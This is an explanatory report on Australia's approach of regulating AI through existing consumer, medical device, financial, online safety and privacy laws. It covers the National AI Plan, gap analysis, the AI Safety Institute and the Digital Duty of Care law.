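# Australia's Department of Industry and the regulation of AI through existing laws

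## Why Australia chose existing laws over an AI act, and how gaps are found

Australia has no general law on artificial intelligence. The federal government regulates AI mainly through laws that apply whatever technology a business uses, including consumer, privacy, medical device and online safety law. It amends those laws where they fall short. It adopted this approach in the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, and dropped an earlier proposal for ten binding duties on high-risk AI. During 2026 it kept amending these laws but also announced AI-specific standards and an AI safety regulator.

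The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) wrote the Plan. DISR makes policy, runs consultations, advises ministers and houses the AI Safety Institute, a small technical body. It cannot fine a company for misleading customers, investigate a privacy breach or order a website to remove an image; other agencies hold those powers. In a submission to the statutory review of the Online Safety Act, DISR said its job was to lead the coordination of work on safe and responsible AI across government. The Plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, keeps this division of labour by leaving agencies and regulators responsible for finding and dealing with AI harms in their own fields.

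| Area | Who makes the policy | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Consumer Law | Treasury, with the states and territories | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission and state agencies |
| Privacy Act 1988 | Attorney-General's Department | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner |
| Copyright Act 1968 | Attorney-General's Department | Mostly rights holders, through the courts |
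| Online Safety Act 2021 | The federal communications department | eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) |
| Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, including medical devices | The federal health department | Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) |
| Banking, insurance and financial services law | Treasury | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority; Australian Securities and Investments Commission |
| Federal agencies' own use of AI (a policy, not a statute) | Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) | Largely the agencies themselves |

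### From guardrails to the National AI Plan

For about two years the government seemed to be heading towards new legislation. Between 1 June and 4 August 2023 it consulted on a discussion paper about whether Australia had the right rules for AI. Industry groups mostly wanted existing laws strengthened or clarified, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to ask for new statutes or an AI act like the one the European Union was then drafting. Together, respondents named at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating.

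On 17 January 2024, the Australian Government published its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. The government accepted that existing laws likely did not do enough to prevent AI harms before they occurred. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, but left open whether it would introduce them by amending existing laws or passing a new one.

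DISR filled in the detail that September. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper, set out ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. They would have had to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. run a risk management process
3. govern their data and secure their systems
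4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. keep humans able to oversee the system and step in
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates content
7. give people a way to challenge outcomes
8. share information along the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. pass a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market.

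The duties also covered general-purpose models. The record-keeping duty would have required anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government.

DISR offered three legal options. The government could write the guardrails into each existing law, sector by sector. It could pass a framework law that defined high-risk AI and the guardrails once, but this law would have no force until Parliament amended other Acts to refer to it. Or it could pass an AI act with enforceable duties and an independent regulator, leaving out sectors such as medical devices where existing law was already adequate.

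DISR expected that regulating AI law by law would make gaps and inconsistencies worse, because agencies would adopt different definitions and some would not prioritise AI for lack of money or technical skill. Duties that apply before a product reaches the market could exist only where a statute already allowed for them. The approach might also take longer to cover the whole economy, and would need strong central coordination. An AI act also had drawbacks, chiefly that it would overlap with existing law and require the government to find or create a regulator.

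The decision of December 2025 was a smaller step than the law-by-law route, which would have put the guardrails into every relevant statute. The government kept the ordinary work of clarifying existing laws, which DISR had treated as a separate stream that would continue under any option. The 2024–25 Budget had already put A$4.2 million into this work, for reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law.

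Much of the argument for relying on existing laws is in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In its interim report of August 2025, the Commission advised ministers to pause all work on the guardrails, do gap analyses first and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort, according to the law firm Allens' client summary, *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). The same month, Treasurer Jim Chalmers promised a review of whether AI needed new laws or could fit into existing ones, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*. The Commission's final report is dated 10 December but came out on 19 December (Dawson and Amir 2026, *Harnessing data and digital technology*). The Plan was already out by then, so the Commission could only welcome it.

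The Productivity Commission had three objections to the guardrails. First, the guardrails would have applied to every high-risk use, even where existing law already dealt with the risk. Second, they would have treated all general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, potentially including everyday tools like ChatGPT. Third, they would have regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, which do not in themselves prevent harm.

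The Commission estimated that AI would likely add about A$116 billion to output over ten years, though with considerable uncertainty, and feared that heavy rules would reduce that gain. Its main evidence was Europe's data protection regulation, after which technology venture investment in Europe fell 24% relative to the United States. The Commission conceded that most of this evidence is short-term. It also found no international model to copy. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws made up about 35% of the OECD's combined output, and those that had passed no AI law made up about 49%.

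Many supporters of gap analysis opposed pausing the guardrails. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* endorsed the analyses, preferred technology-neutral fixes and opposed a comprehensive AI act, but rejected the pause. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) wanted a quick, high-level review alongside the guardrails process. The Commission replied that it would be unclear how guardrails drafted without the analyses fitted with other rules.

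The reversal may have other explanations. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, observe that the government abandoned the guardrails around the time Donald Trump's second presidency began, though they do not offer the timing as proof. Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* reads the government's Plan as ending the guardrails without explicitly ruling out an AI act.

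### How a gap analysis works

A gap analysis is a review of whether existing law covers a given AI harm and, if not, what should change. To illustrate the Commission's method, suppose an employer buys a tool that scores job applicants, and the tool marks women down.

The reviewer first names the harm precisely and compares it with what happens without AI. Human recruiters discriminate too, so the reviewer asks whether the tool adds risk by making discrimination more common, spreading it over more applicants or making it harder to spot.

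The next step is to identify the law that covers the harm. Discrimination law prohibits the outcome whatever method the employer used, so the basic prohibition has no gap. Problems tend to start with definitions, such as whether the statute's wording covers the software supplier as well as the employer. In both the consumer law and therapeutic goods reviews, the word "manufacturer" was difficult to apply when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product.

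Then the reviewer asks who is liable, which for the Commission depends partly on who had the power to reduce the risk. The employer chose the tool, the supplier tuned it, and the developer of the underlying model may not know of either. Proof is a separate problem, because a rejected applicant cannot see the score and even an expert may struggle to show that sex caused it. Finally, the reviewer asks whether the remedy is adequate. Compensating one applicant does little if the tool goes on scoring thousands of others.

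Only after all this does anyone choose a response. The Productivity Commission sorted gaps into four kinds and matched a response to each:

- **A new harm, or one that used to be rare.** Legislate against the outcome. Sexual deepfakes were once difficult and costly to make. When AI made them cheap, Parliament passed the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024, which bans sharing sexual images without consent whether they are real or fake.
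- **A law that may not apply when AI does the act.** Amend the wording.
- **A law that applies, but AI makes breaches far more common,** as with fraud. Try better enforcement or higher penalties first.
- **A law that applies, but liability is hard to pin down.** Work through it statute by statute, because no single fix will suit them all.

The order of preference is guidance, then amendments to existing law, then a new technology-neutral law, and finally AI-specific law. The Commission did not rule out AI-specific law, and pointed out that Australia already has technology-specific rules for imported cars, which must meet detailed design standards.

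The Commission presented the TGA's review of therapeutic goods law as the template for future reviews, but wanted those reviews to state which specific harms each change would address and who should do any follow-up work. It counted the reviews by the health department, the TGA and Treasury as complete, although eight days earlier the Plan had described the health review as still under way. The Reserve Bank and the prudential regulator were monitoring AI but had announced no public reviews.

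The government does not appear to have published a consolidated gap analysis, then or since, only separate agency reviews. Something closer to a full analysis did exist inside government. Under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR, 2026) released an email dated 9 November 2025 with the subject "Draft AI Plan and Regulatory Mapping documents" and a Cabinet marking. In another email, which the Department of Home Affairs released, DISR's AI Governance Branch asks recipients to indicate where a harm or legal instrument falls within a current or planned review. The public still cannot check which harms officials judged covered, which they judged uncovered, and which nobody had examined.

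A full gap analysis may never have been realistic. HTI told the Commission that it was too big a task, and unnecessary, and that the government should go straight to the areas of greatest risk. Asking for a gap analysis is also a respectable way to slow a law down. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails* reports that the head of the Business Council called for a comprehensive one before any expansion of workplace protections.

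### The AI Safety Institute

The Plan gave the AI Safety Institute the job of collecting reports of gaps that each regulator finds in its own statute. The institute also gives regulators and ministers technical advice. Industry minister Tim Ayres said it would operate from his department and advise on regulatory reform and on capability gaps within government. It has no enforcement powers.

Australia's AI safety institute has a small budget. Pulse+IT's *New AI safety institute to launch* (2025) reported a commitment of A$29.9 million. Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) gives A$29.4 million over four years, or a little over A$7 million a year. By Weatherall's figures, Canada spends about A$10 million a year on its institute and Singapore about A$11 million, while Britain allocated around A$460 million to its own in a single spending review.

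In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, assistant minister Andrew Charlton gave the fullest account of the early work of Australia's AI Safety Institute. He said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, and that in May Australia had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share methods and expertise. The institute was also working with the Gradient Institute, a Sydney research non-profit, to study what goes wrong when many AI agents interact, and supporting a project at CSIRO, the national science agency, on how humans can oversee highly capable systems. The institute's *About us* page also lists joint testing exercises with other countries and agreements with frontier AI labs.

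Nearly all of this concerns the models. Charlton said the institute works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself", but he gave no example of a regulator reporting a legal gap to it, or of a law changing as a result. However, the institute was only a few months old.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters argue first that existing regulators have the expertise. The TGA already knows what makes a diagnostic device unsafe, and a new AI regulator would have to learn it. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, said in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* that an approach built on gap analysis "is to be welcomed" because AI's applications are so complex and diverse. But the Gradient Institute (2025) objected that the Commission's plan assumes policymakers, regulators and courts have the technical capacity to judge the risks of every form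 of AI, and that AI will change slowly enough for them to keep up. The government's answer to the first concern is the AI Safety Institute, which has A$7 million a year, but there is no obvious answer to the second.

McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) warned in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* that a general AI law could also duplicate other rules, giving companies two sets of duties for one product, and that companies could evade it by redesigning the product to fall outside the legal definition of AI. A ban on the harmful outcome would apply whether or not the product counted as AI. DISR's 2024 paper, however, proposed to avoid duplication by exempting sectors with equivalent rules.

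Each side argues that the other's approach creates legal uncertainty. The Productivity Commission held that new, untested rules raise uncertainty because courts have to interpret them and they may overlap with old ones. Bello y Villarino and Fraser, writing for the ADM+S Centre, a research centre on automated decision-making, reply that the old rules are just as untested on AI. They found almost no test cases in negligence, administrative, discrimination or consumer law. They also argue that complex, semi-autonomous systems make it very hard to assign responsibility under laws written for people. Their argument seems stronger, because a company can read the Consumer Law today without knowing how a judge will apply it to a chatbot.

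Charlton defended the approach as "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". That can be true for one well-defined harm, and the deepfake offence is a decent example. But in 2024 DISR expected the approach to be slower across the whole economy, because each agency must find the gaps in its laws, draft amendments and wait for Parliament to consider them. In December 2025 the second round of privacy reform still had no clear timetable.

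Critics worry most about harms that no single statute covers. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, called reliance on older legislation "a structural gamble" and criticised Ayres for not explaining how Australia would handle risks that cut across privacy, competition, employment, national security and democratic integrity at once. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), from the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, drew on 64 experts. In it, 86% of ratings judged current measures inadequate against misuse of open-weight models (those anyone can download and alter), and 80% judged them inadequate against AI agents taking unauthorised actions. These ratings are opinions gathered by advocates and are weak evidence of what any particular Act covers. The government replies that the AI Safety Institute shares information across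 portfolios so that regulators can act together, but this helps only if the regulators have the necessary powers between them.

A related complaint is that many existing laws work by punishing or compensating after someone is hurt, which ministers conceded in January 2024 was probably not enough. The defence is that some existing regimes act earlier. The TGA checks many medical devices before sale, and online safety codes require services to prevent certain material from appearing. Regimes without such powers need amending, and that depends on a gap analysis first finding the problem.

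No single agency was responsible for AI regulation as a whole, either. In the same month as the Plan, Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported that DISR would not set up the permanent expert advisory body that the 2024–25 Budget had set aside money for. Bello y Villarino and Fraser counted at least 21 mandatory or near-mandatory federal and state policies on AI in government alone, and said the approach needed more coordination between agencies than Australia had yet seen. DISR could convene those agencies but could not make any of them prioritise AI. The government partly conceded the point in July 2026, when it set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department.

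Frontier AI is the hardest case for the existing-law approach, as McCalman and colleagues, early advocates of that approach, anticipated. They wanted existing law to govern how people use AI, because a biased credit model is a credit problem and a faulty diagnostic tool is a medical one. But they wanted technology-specific rules for developers of the most capable models, much like the rules Australia already has for gene technology and nuclear materials. Such a model can have a dangerous capability before anyone has applied it to any sector, so no sector's regulator is in a position to stop it. The Commission's method, which examines AI use by use, will have trouble finding this kind of gap however carefully each agency applies it.

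## What consumer, health, finance and online safety regulators have done

Most AI products are ordinary goods and services with some AI in them, not frontier models, and regulators already cover the shops, clinics, banks and websites that use them. How well existing law fits AI varies considerably between regulators, and online safety law has changed the most.

### Consumer law

The Australian Consumer Law applies to almost everything businesses sell to the public. It bans misleading conduct even when it is unintentional, and it attaches guarantees to each sale. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the shop can be liable just as if a salesperson had invented it.

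Treasury began a review of AI and the consumer law in October 2024 and published the results a year later. Treasury examined whether the law's established principles work for AI products, whether buyers can get a remedy when those products fail, and how to divide liability among the companies that make and sell them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported in the National AI Plan that Treasury had concluded buyers of AI products have the same protections, including on safety, as buyers of anything else. Treasury found only "minor opportunities" to clarify the rules. The government said it would consult the states and territories and make the changes "when appropriate".

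It is unclear whether an AI product is a good or a service. The law counts computer software as goods, but a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers looks more like a service. Goods must be of acceptable quality no matter how careful the maker was. Services come with a guarantee of due care and skill, so a customer may have to show that the supplier was careless, which is hard when nobody outside the company can see how it trained the model.

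Under the defence for undiscoverable defects, a manufacturer is not liable for a safety defect if scientific knowledge at the time of supply could not have revealed it. AI developers often cannot predict how their models will fail, so they may be able to use this defence more often than makers of simpler products such as toasters. Removing it for AI would therefore be a substantive change to the law.

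Surveillance pricing, a newer practice, is also hard to regulate under existing law. A seller uses personal data to estimate how much each customer will pay, and charges accordingly. A ban on misleading conduct applies to a seller who advertises a fake discount, but not to one who charges two people different prices without saying anything false to either. Neither customer is likely to find out.

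The other is shopping by AI agents, programs that choose and buy things for their users. Under the Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it without a person checking. An agent's purchase therefore probably binds its user. The Act also lets people withdraw some typing errors if the seller's system gave them no chance to fix them. Parliament wrote that rule for someone who orders 100 chairs instead of 10, and it poorly suits an agent that misunderstood what its user wanted.

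The best-known enforcement case so far is about how a company sold its AI. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers when it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 and raised the price. The annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159. According to the regulator, Microsoft told customers to pay more or cancel, and only those who started cancelling learned that they could keep the old plan at the old price. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. The allegation doesn't depend on the new feature being AI, so the case offers little guidance on how the law treats an AI product that gives bad advice or injures someone.

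### Medical devices and health care

Under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The supplier must generally enter a device in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration asks for more evidence for riskier devices.

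If a clinic buys an AI note-taker that records and transcribes consultations, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) does not regulate the tool, because transcription is not a medical purpose and so the tool is not a medical device. The doctor is responsible for the patient's record, just as with notes typed by a person. If the tool turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain" and the doctor signs the note without reading it, the doctor is accountable for the mistake. The clinic might have a consumer law claim against the vendor, and it must also meet consent and privacy requirements.

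Then the vendor updates the software, and the note from a consultation about breathlessness now ends with a suggestion that the patient may have a blood clot in the lung, which the doctor never mentioned. The software's maker now intends it to help with diagnosis, which makes it a medical device. It would not be one if it only summarised what people said in the consultation.

The manufacturer also becomes responsible for holding evidence that the tool is safe and performs as intended. The sponsor, the Australian business that imports or supplies the tool, must get it onto the register and report serious problems. The doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. A tool that helps doctors diagnose a clot in the lung would normally fall in the second-highest of the four main risk classes, because such a clot can be fatal without urgent treatment.

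Software can be exempt from inclusion on the register if it only makes recommendations to health professionals, leaves the judgement to them and does not process medical images or signals from other devices. Exempt software is still a medical device and must still meet safety requirements. A vendor of note-taking software would have an incentive to argue that its product qualifies for the exemption.

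The TGA's review of medical device software, published in July 2025, found the framework largely sound but identified problems with definitions and with software that changes after approval. The TGA was also concerned that some AI note-takers had begun suggesting diagnoses or treatments without being on the register. The rule was clear enough in those cases, but a vendor can turn a note-taker into a medical device with an update that the clinic may barely notice.

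A general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside medical device law if its maker does not intend or promote it for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The TGA considers advertising and instructions as well as disclaimers, so a company that markets a chatbot as a doctor cannot avoid the law by denying it in the small print.

The TGA asked about products, while the Health Department set out to review how AI affects health care regulation as a whole. That includes matters that approving a device cannot settle, such as how a hospital supervises staff who rely on it.

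### Banking, insurance and financial services

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices how financial firms treat their customers, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds to keep them financially sound. Both enforce binding rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI, so the Department of Industry, Science and Resources understated their powers when it described them as providing "guidance" on AI.

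A bank that uses another company's model to assess home loans must still make reasonable inquiries about the borrower and avoid unsuitable loans. Its licence also requires it to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". It cannot pass these duties to the model's supplier.

APRA's operational risk standard, in force since July 2025, requires the bank to manage the risks of depending on outside suppliers and to keep critical operations going during a disruption. If the model is essential to one of those operations, the bank needs a plan in case it fails or the supplier withdraws it. A separate standard requires the bank to report serious information security incidents to APRA within 72 hours. APRA also publishes non-binding practice guides on how to meet the standards.

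The Financial Accountability Regime makes named executives personally responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches in the areas they run. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. An executive who let a faulty model run for months could not avoid responsibility simply by blaming the data scientists.

ASIC's main study of AI, from October 2024, suggests that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it. It examined 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms. Just over half the firms had a policy that considered fairness to consumers or bias, and fewer had one on telling customers about AI. ASIC used the study to point out that firms' existing duties already applied to AI, and did not create new ones.

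Finance probably has the fewest gaps of the four fields, because the law holds institutions responsible whatever tools they use and a specialist regulator can demand their records. A customer who is refused a loan can't demand those records, and will struggle to show that a model treated them unfairly. Because the duties are general, each bank also decides for itself how much testing for bias is enough, unless ASIC or a court disagrees.

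### Online safety codes and standards

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for their own part of the internet, such as search engines or social media. The regulator, eSafety, registers a code if the code protects the public adequately, and can otherwise write a binding standard. A registered code covers every company in that part of the industry, including those that didn't help draft it. If a company breaks a code, eSafety can order it to comply. If the company refuses, eSafety can seek a court penalty, the maximum for which was A$49.5 million in late 2025.

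The first codes and standards deal with the worst material, including child sexual abuse and terrorist content. eSafety wrote two standards itself, which took effect on 22 December 2024. One covers generative AI services at high risk of producing such material, along with platforms that distribute AI models.

A second set of codes protects children from material that adults may lawfully see. Search engines had to comply from 27 December 2025, and companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, from 9 March 2026. Providers of chatbots that can produce sexual content or encourage self-harm must check users' ages and keep children away from that material.

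eSafety has got some results without going to court. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company behind several "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Australian schoolchildren had been among the victims. By late November the company had cut off access from Australia. In October eSafety also sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion chatbots, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, ordering them to explain how they protected children. A notice of this kind forces a company to answer questions, but does not make it change the product.

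The codes also miss some harms because they mostly cover types of content. A chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old every night that nobody else understands her may never produce anything sexual or violent. The relationship itself harms her, and a list of forbidden material is a poor way to regulate it.

### The Digital Duty of Care

Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November. The vote was 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The new law will replace the industry codes and standards with a general duty, according to Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026). It is not yet in force, so chatbot providers still have to follow the codes.

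Australia's digital duty of care law will require providers to take all appropriate and reasonably practicable steps to keep their services safe for Australians. It covers services including social media, games, search engines, app stores and those that generate material with AI (Faisal, 2026, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law*). Companies will have to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them before anyone gets hurt. They must produce written risk assessments every year that cover addictive features like endless scrolling (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). Social media users will be able to switch off algorithmic feeds. eSafety will also get stronger powers against nudify apps, which the National AI Plan had listed as still under consideration.

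The provision on chatbots and children came from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, and the government accepted it in October. Stan summarises it as meaning that chatbots "will be barred from building emotional intimacy with children", but the wording that the House passed is narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes that wording from the Guardian. It applies only if a chatbot simulates emotional intimacy and also encourages or fosters "a child's dependence on it in ...". That would plainly cover a companion that urges a child to stay home and talk to it instead of seeing friends, but not a friendly homework tutor.

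The amendment adds this behaviour to the law's definition of harmful material and conduct, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Services then have to protect children from it, but children can still use chatbots. The focus on behaviour directly addresses the gap in the codes. It will also be hard to apply, because a provider would have to distinguish a child who likes a chatbot from one who has given up on relationships with people.

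The rest of the law changed in the Senate, where the government needed the Greens' votes. The Greens negotiated an increase in the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue if that is larger, as it is for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. Communications minister Anika Wells said that 5% is between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%, and that European courts tend to award only part of the maximum.

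The Greens also won a right for individuals and groups to sue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, who said the original framework had no dedicated route to compensation for people already harmed. The lack of such a route had been a common complaint about relying on regulators. A separate complaints body will offer a quicker option than court.

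Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), which relies on CryptoSlate's reading of the bill, says claimants must show that the provider breached its duty and that the breach substantially contributed to their harm. One harmful conversation does not prove a breach, so parents whose child became dependent on a chatbot would need evidence about the company's safeguards as well as the chat logs. Courts will be able to award damages, including for emotional distress, issue injunctions or order an apology. People will be able to bring a claim until they turn 21 or until six years after the harm, whichever is later.

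The duty and the right to sue both begin 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into an Act, so neither can start before late November 2027.

### Objections to the duty

The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that the law would place "disproportionate compliance burdens" on American companies. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) records that cost and regulatory burden also came up in the Senate inquiry. The government argues that large companies already do much of this work elsewhere. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* cites an independent review of the Online Safety Act, which predicted that a duty of care would bring Australia closer to overseas rules and so cut costs for international services. The review also called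 for requirements that depend on a service's size and risk. Wells said low-risk sites, such as those of a café or a bookkeeper, would fall outside the law.

This answer is reasonable for Meta or Google, which already deal with similar laws in Europe and Britain. It is less convincing for a small company that makes a companion chatbot, because the chatbot is too risky for the exemption and the company may have no compliance department. But small companies made several of the chatbots that worried eSafety, so exempting them would defeat much of the purpose.

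The complaint that the law is vague is harder to dismiss. Opposition communications spokesperson Sarah Henderson said it rests on "undefined concepts of harm", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The law does name particular harms, including bullying and eating disorder material for children, and companies have some protection because they need only do what is reasonably practicable. But it does not specify how much warmth from a chatbot is too much. A more precise rule would be easier to follow, but companies could also design around it more easily. eSafety could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance during the year before the duty begins, and courts will have to settle the rest.

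Critics also fear the bill will restrict free speech. Brat argued that large penalties and loosely defined harms will lead platforms to remove lawful posts to be safe, and opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia had earlier said that the September draft left too much power with the communications minister. Wells replied that the rules on hatred of women target material promoting violence and harassment to children and leave people free to disagree with feminism. The bill also excludes some kinds of material from its definitions of harm. Neither point fully answers Brat's argument, because a company facing a fine of 5% of its revenue has good reason to delete doubtful posts even when the law would protect them.

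Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. On the current timetable, the duty may have been in force for only a few months by then.

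## Privacy, copyright and the government's own use of AI

Online safety law deals mainly with a chatbot's effects on its users. Privacy and copyright law also apply earlier, when a developer gathers data to train the chatbot.

### How the Privacy Act applies to AI

The Privacy Act 1988 regulates how organisations handle personal information, whatever technology they use. A company may collect only what it reasonably needs for its work. It can generally use the information only for the original purpose or a related one the person would expect. It usually also needs consent for sensitive information, such as health records or face scans used to identify people. These duties cover the records in a training set, the customer details an employee pastes into a chatbot, and anything the chatbot produces about a named person, even if false.

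The Privacy Act still covers personal information when it is on a public website. In 2021 the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), found that the American company Clearview AI had broken the Act by scraping photographs of Australians from the web to build a face recognition tool. Data that no longer identifies anyone is outside the Act. In 2025 the OAIC closed its inquiries into I-MED, a radiology chain that had supplied patients' scans to a company training a diagnostic model. It was satisfied that I-MED had removed enough identifying detail, so I-MED had not needed the patients' consent.

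The Privacy Act exempts registered political parties, news organisations doing journalism, private employers handling records about their own staff, and most businesses with annual turnover of A$3 million or less. Sprintlaw's *Automated Decision Making* gives a small physiotherapy clinic as an example of a business that the Act covers despite its size, because it provides a health service. The exemption for staff records does not necessarily extend to job applicants, which matters because recruitment is a common use of AI.

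Enforcement has recently become stricter. According to *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026), since the 2024 amendments a privacy policy that lacks required content can cost an organisation up to A$66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. The OAIC checked about 60 organisations' policies this year and found problems in a significant proportion. On 3 December it announced its first infringement and compliance notices under the new powers (OAIC, 2026).

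### The rule on automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose certain automated decisions. Parliament passed this rule in 2024 and gave organisations two years to prepare. It applies to federal agencies as well as businesses. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
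- It is reasonable to expect that the decision will significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The Act's examples of significant decisions include granting or refusing a statutory benefit, changing someone's rights under a contract, and giving or denying access to an important service. A loan decision made by a bank's model would clearly qualify, but a program's film recommendation almost certainly would not. The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) treated personalised prices as an edge case.

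The rule still applies when a person reviews the decision, because the first condition covers programs that do only part of the work. Suppose a tool scores 500 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The recruiter chooses whom to hire, but the tool has in practice rejected 480 people. OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper submission questions* describes a fictional aged-care agency where staff decide who is eligible after a chatbot summarises each file and makes a recommendation. The regulator put this to the public as an open question in May and released its guidance on 30 September. Neely (2026) reports in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that under the guidance, the duty to disclose remains even if a person checks the output.

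The rule is broader than its European counterpart, which targets decisions "based solely on automated processing" (Allens' *Automated decision making transparency*, 2026). It also covers ordinary software. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* (2026) quotes the OAIC as confirming that chatbots and other generative tools count as computer programs. The rule applies to any qualifying decision after the start date, even if the organisation collected the information before then (Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*).

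However, the rule requires very little disclosure. An organisation's privacy policy has to list the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they substantially help to make. The organisation does not have to tell a rejected applicant that a program scored her, explain the score or have a person look again, though she could learn from the policy that it screens applicants by computer. European law covers fewer decisions but gives people more rights over them, including the right to ask for a human to step in.

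### The second round of privacy reform

A 2023 review by the Attorney-General's Department proposed 116 changes to the Privacy Act, and the 2024 amendments dealt with 23 of them, according to Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026). The government released a draft of the next amendments, the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill, on 31 August 2026.

The draft's main change is a single test that would require any collection, use or disclosure of personal information to be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". An organisation would have to consider seven factors, including whether a reasonable person would expect the practice, whether less data would be enough, whether people have a genuine choice, and whether the benefits justify the risk of harm. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft, says that describing a practice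 in a privacy policy would not by itself make people expect it. A social network that wanted to train a model on ten years of family photographs could therefore not rely on a sentence it had added to its policy the month before. But it would no longer have an express duty to get consent for an unexpected new use, so people's protection would depend largely on how strictly the regulator and the courts applied the test.

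The draft also makes clear that an organisation collects information when it infers that information from other data, including with AI. The department's example is a company that takes an order for a halal meal. The order alone is not sensitive information. If the company later uses it to infer the customer's religion and advertise a religious festival, it has collected sensitive information and generally needs consent. This matters for AI because models are good at inferring things people never disclosed, such as an illness or a pregnancy.

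One change would help developers by letting organisations collect sensitive information from publicly available documents without consent. These documents could include photographs and social media posts, even those behind a paywall or a free registration page. Collection would still have to be fair and reasonable. It is unclear how a case like Clearview's would end under this exception, because the company collected public photographs but then computed face templates that the photographs did not contain.

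Under the draft, de-identified data could become personal information again. A hospital's data set might identify nobody today, but better tools or another data set could later make it possible to pick out patients. Companies that train AI on de-identified data, as in the I-MED case, would have to keep checking that nobody can be identified from it.

People could also ask large digital platforms to destroy information about them. The right would apply to online services whose corporate group earns at least A$500 million a year, or which have at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia. A platform could refuse if destruction was technically impossible or infeasible after it had taken reasonable steps. AI developers would probably use this exception often, because they can easily delete a user's chat history but can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from it.

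When a supplier processes data on a client's documented instructions, the draft would leave most of the responsibility with the client, though the supplier would still have duties such as security. A transcription company that used its clients' recordings to train its own model without instructions to do so would be directly responsible.

The draft leaves out two changes that the government accepted, at least in principle, in 2023: removing the small business exemption and letting people ask how an automated decision about them was made. The second omission matters more for AI, because people will get so little information under the rule that starts on 10 December.

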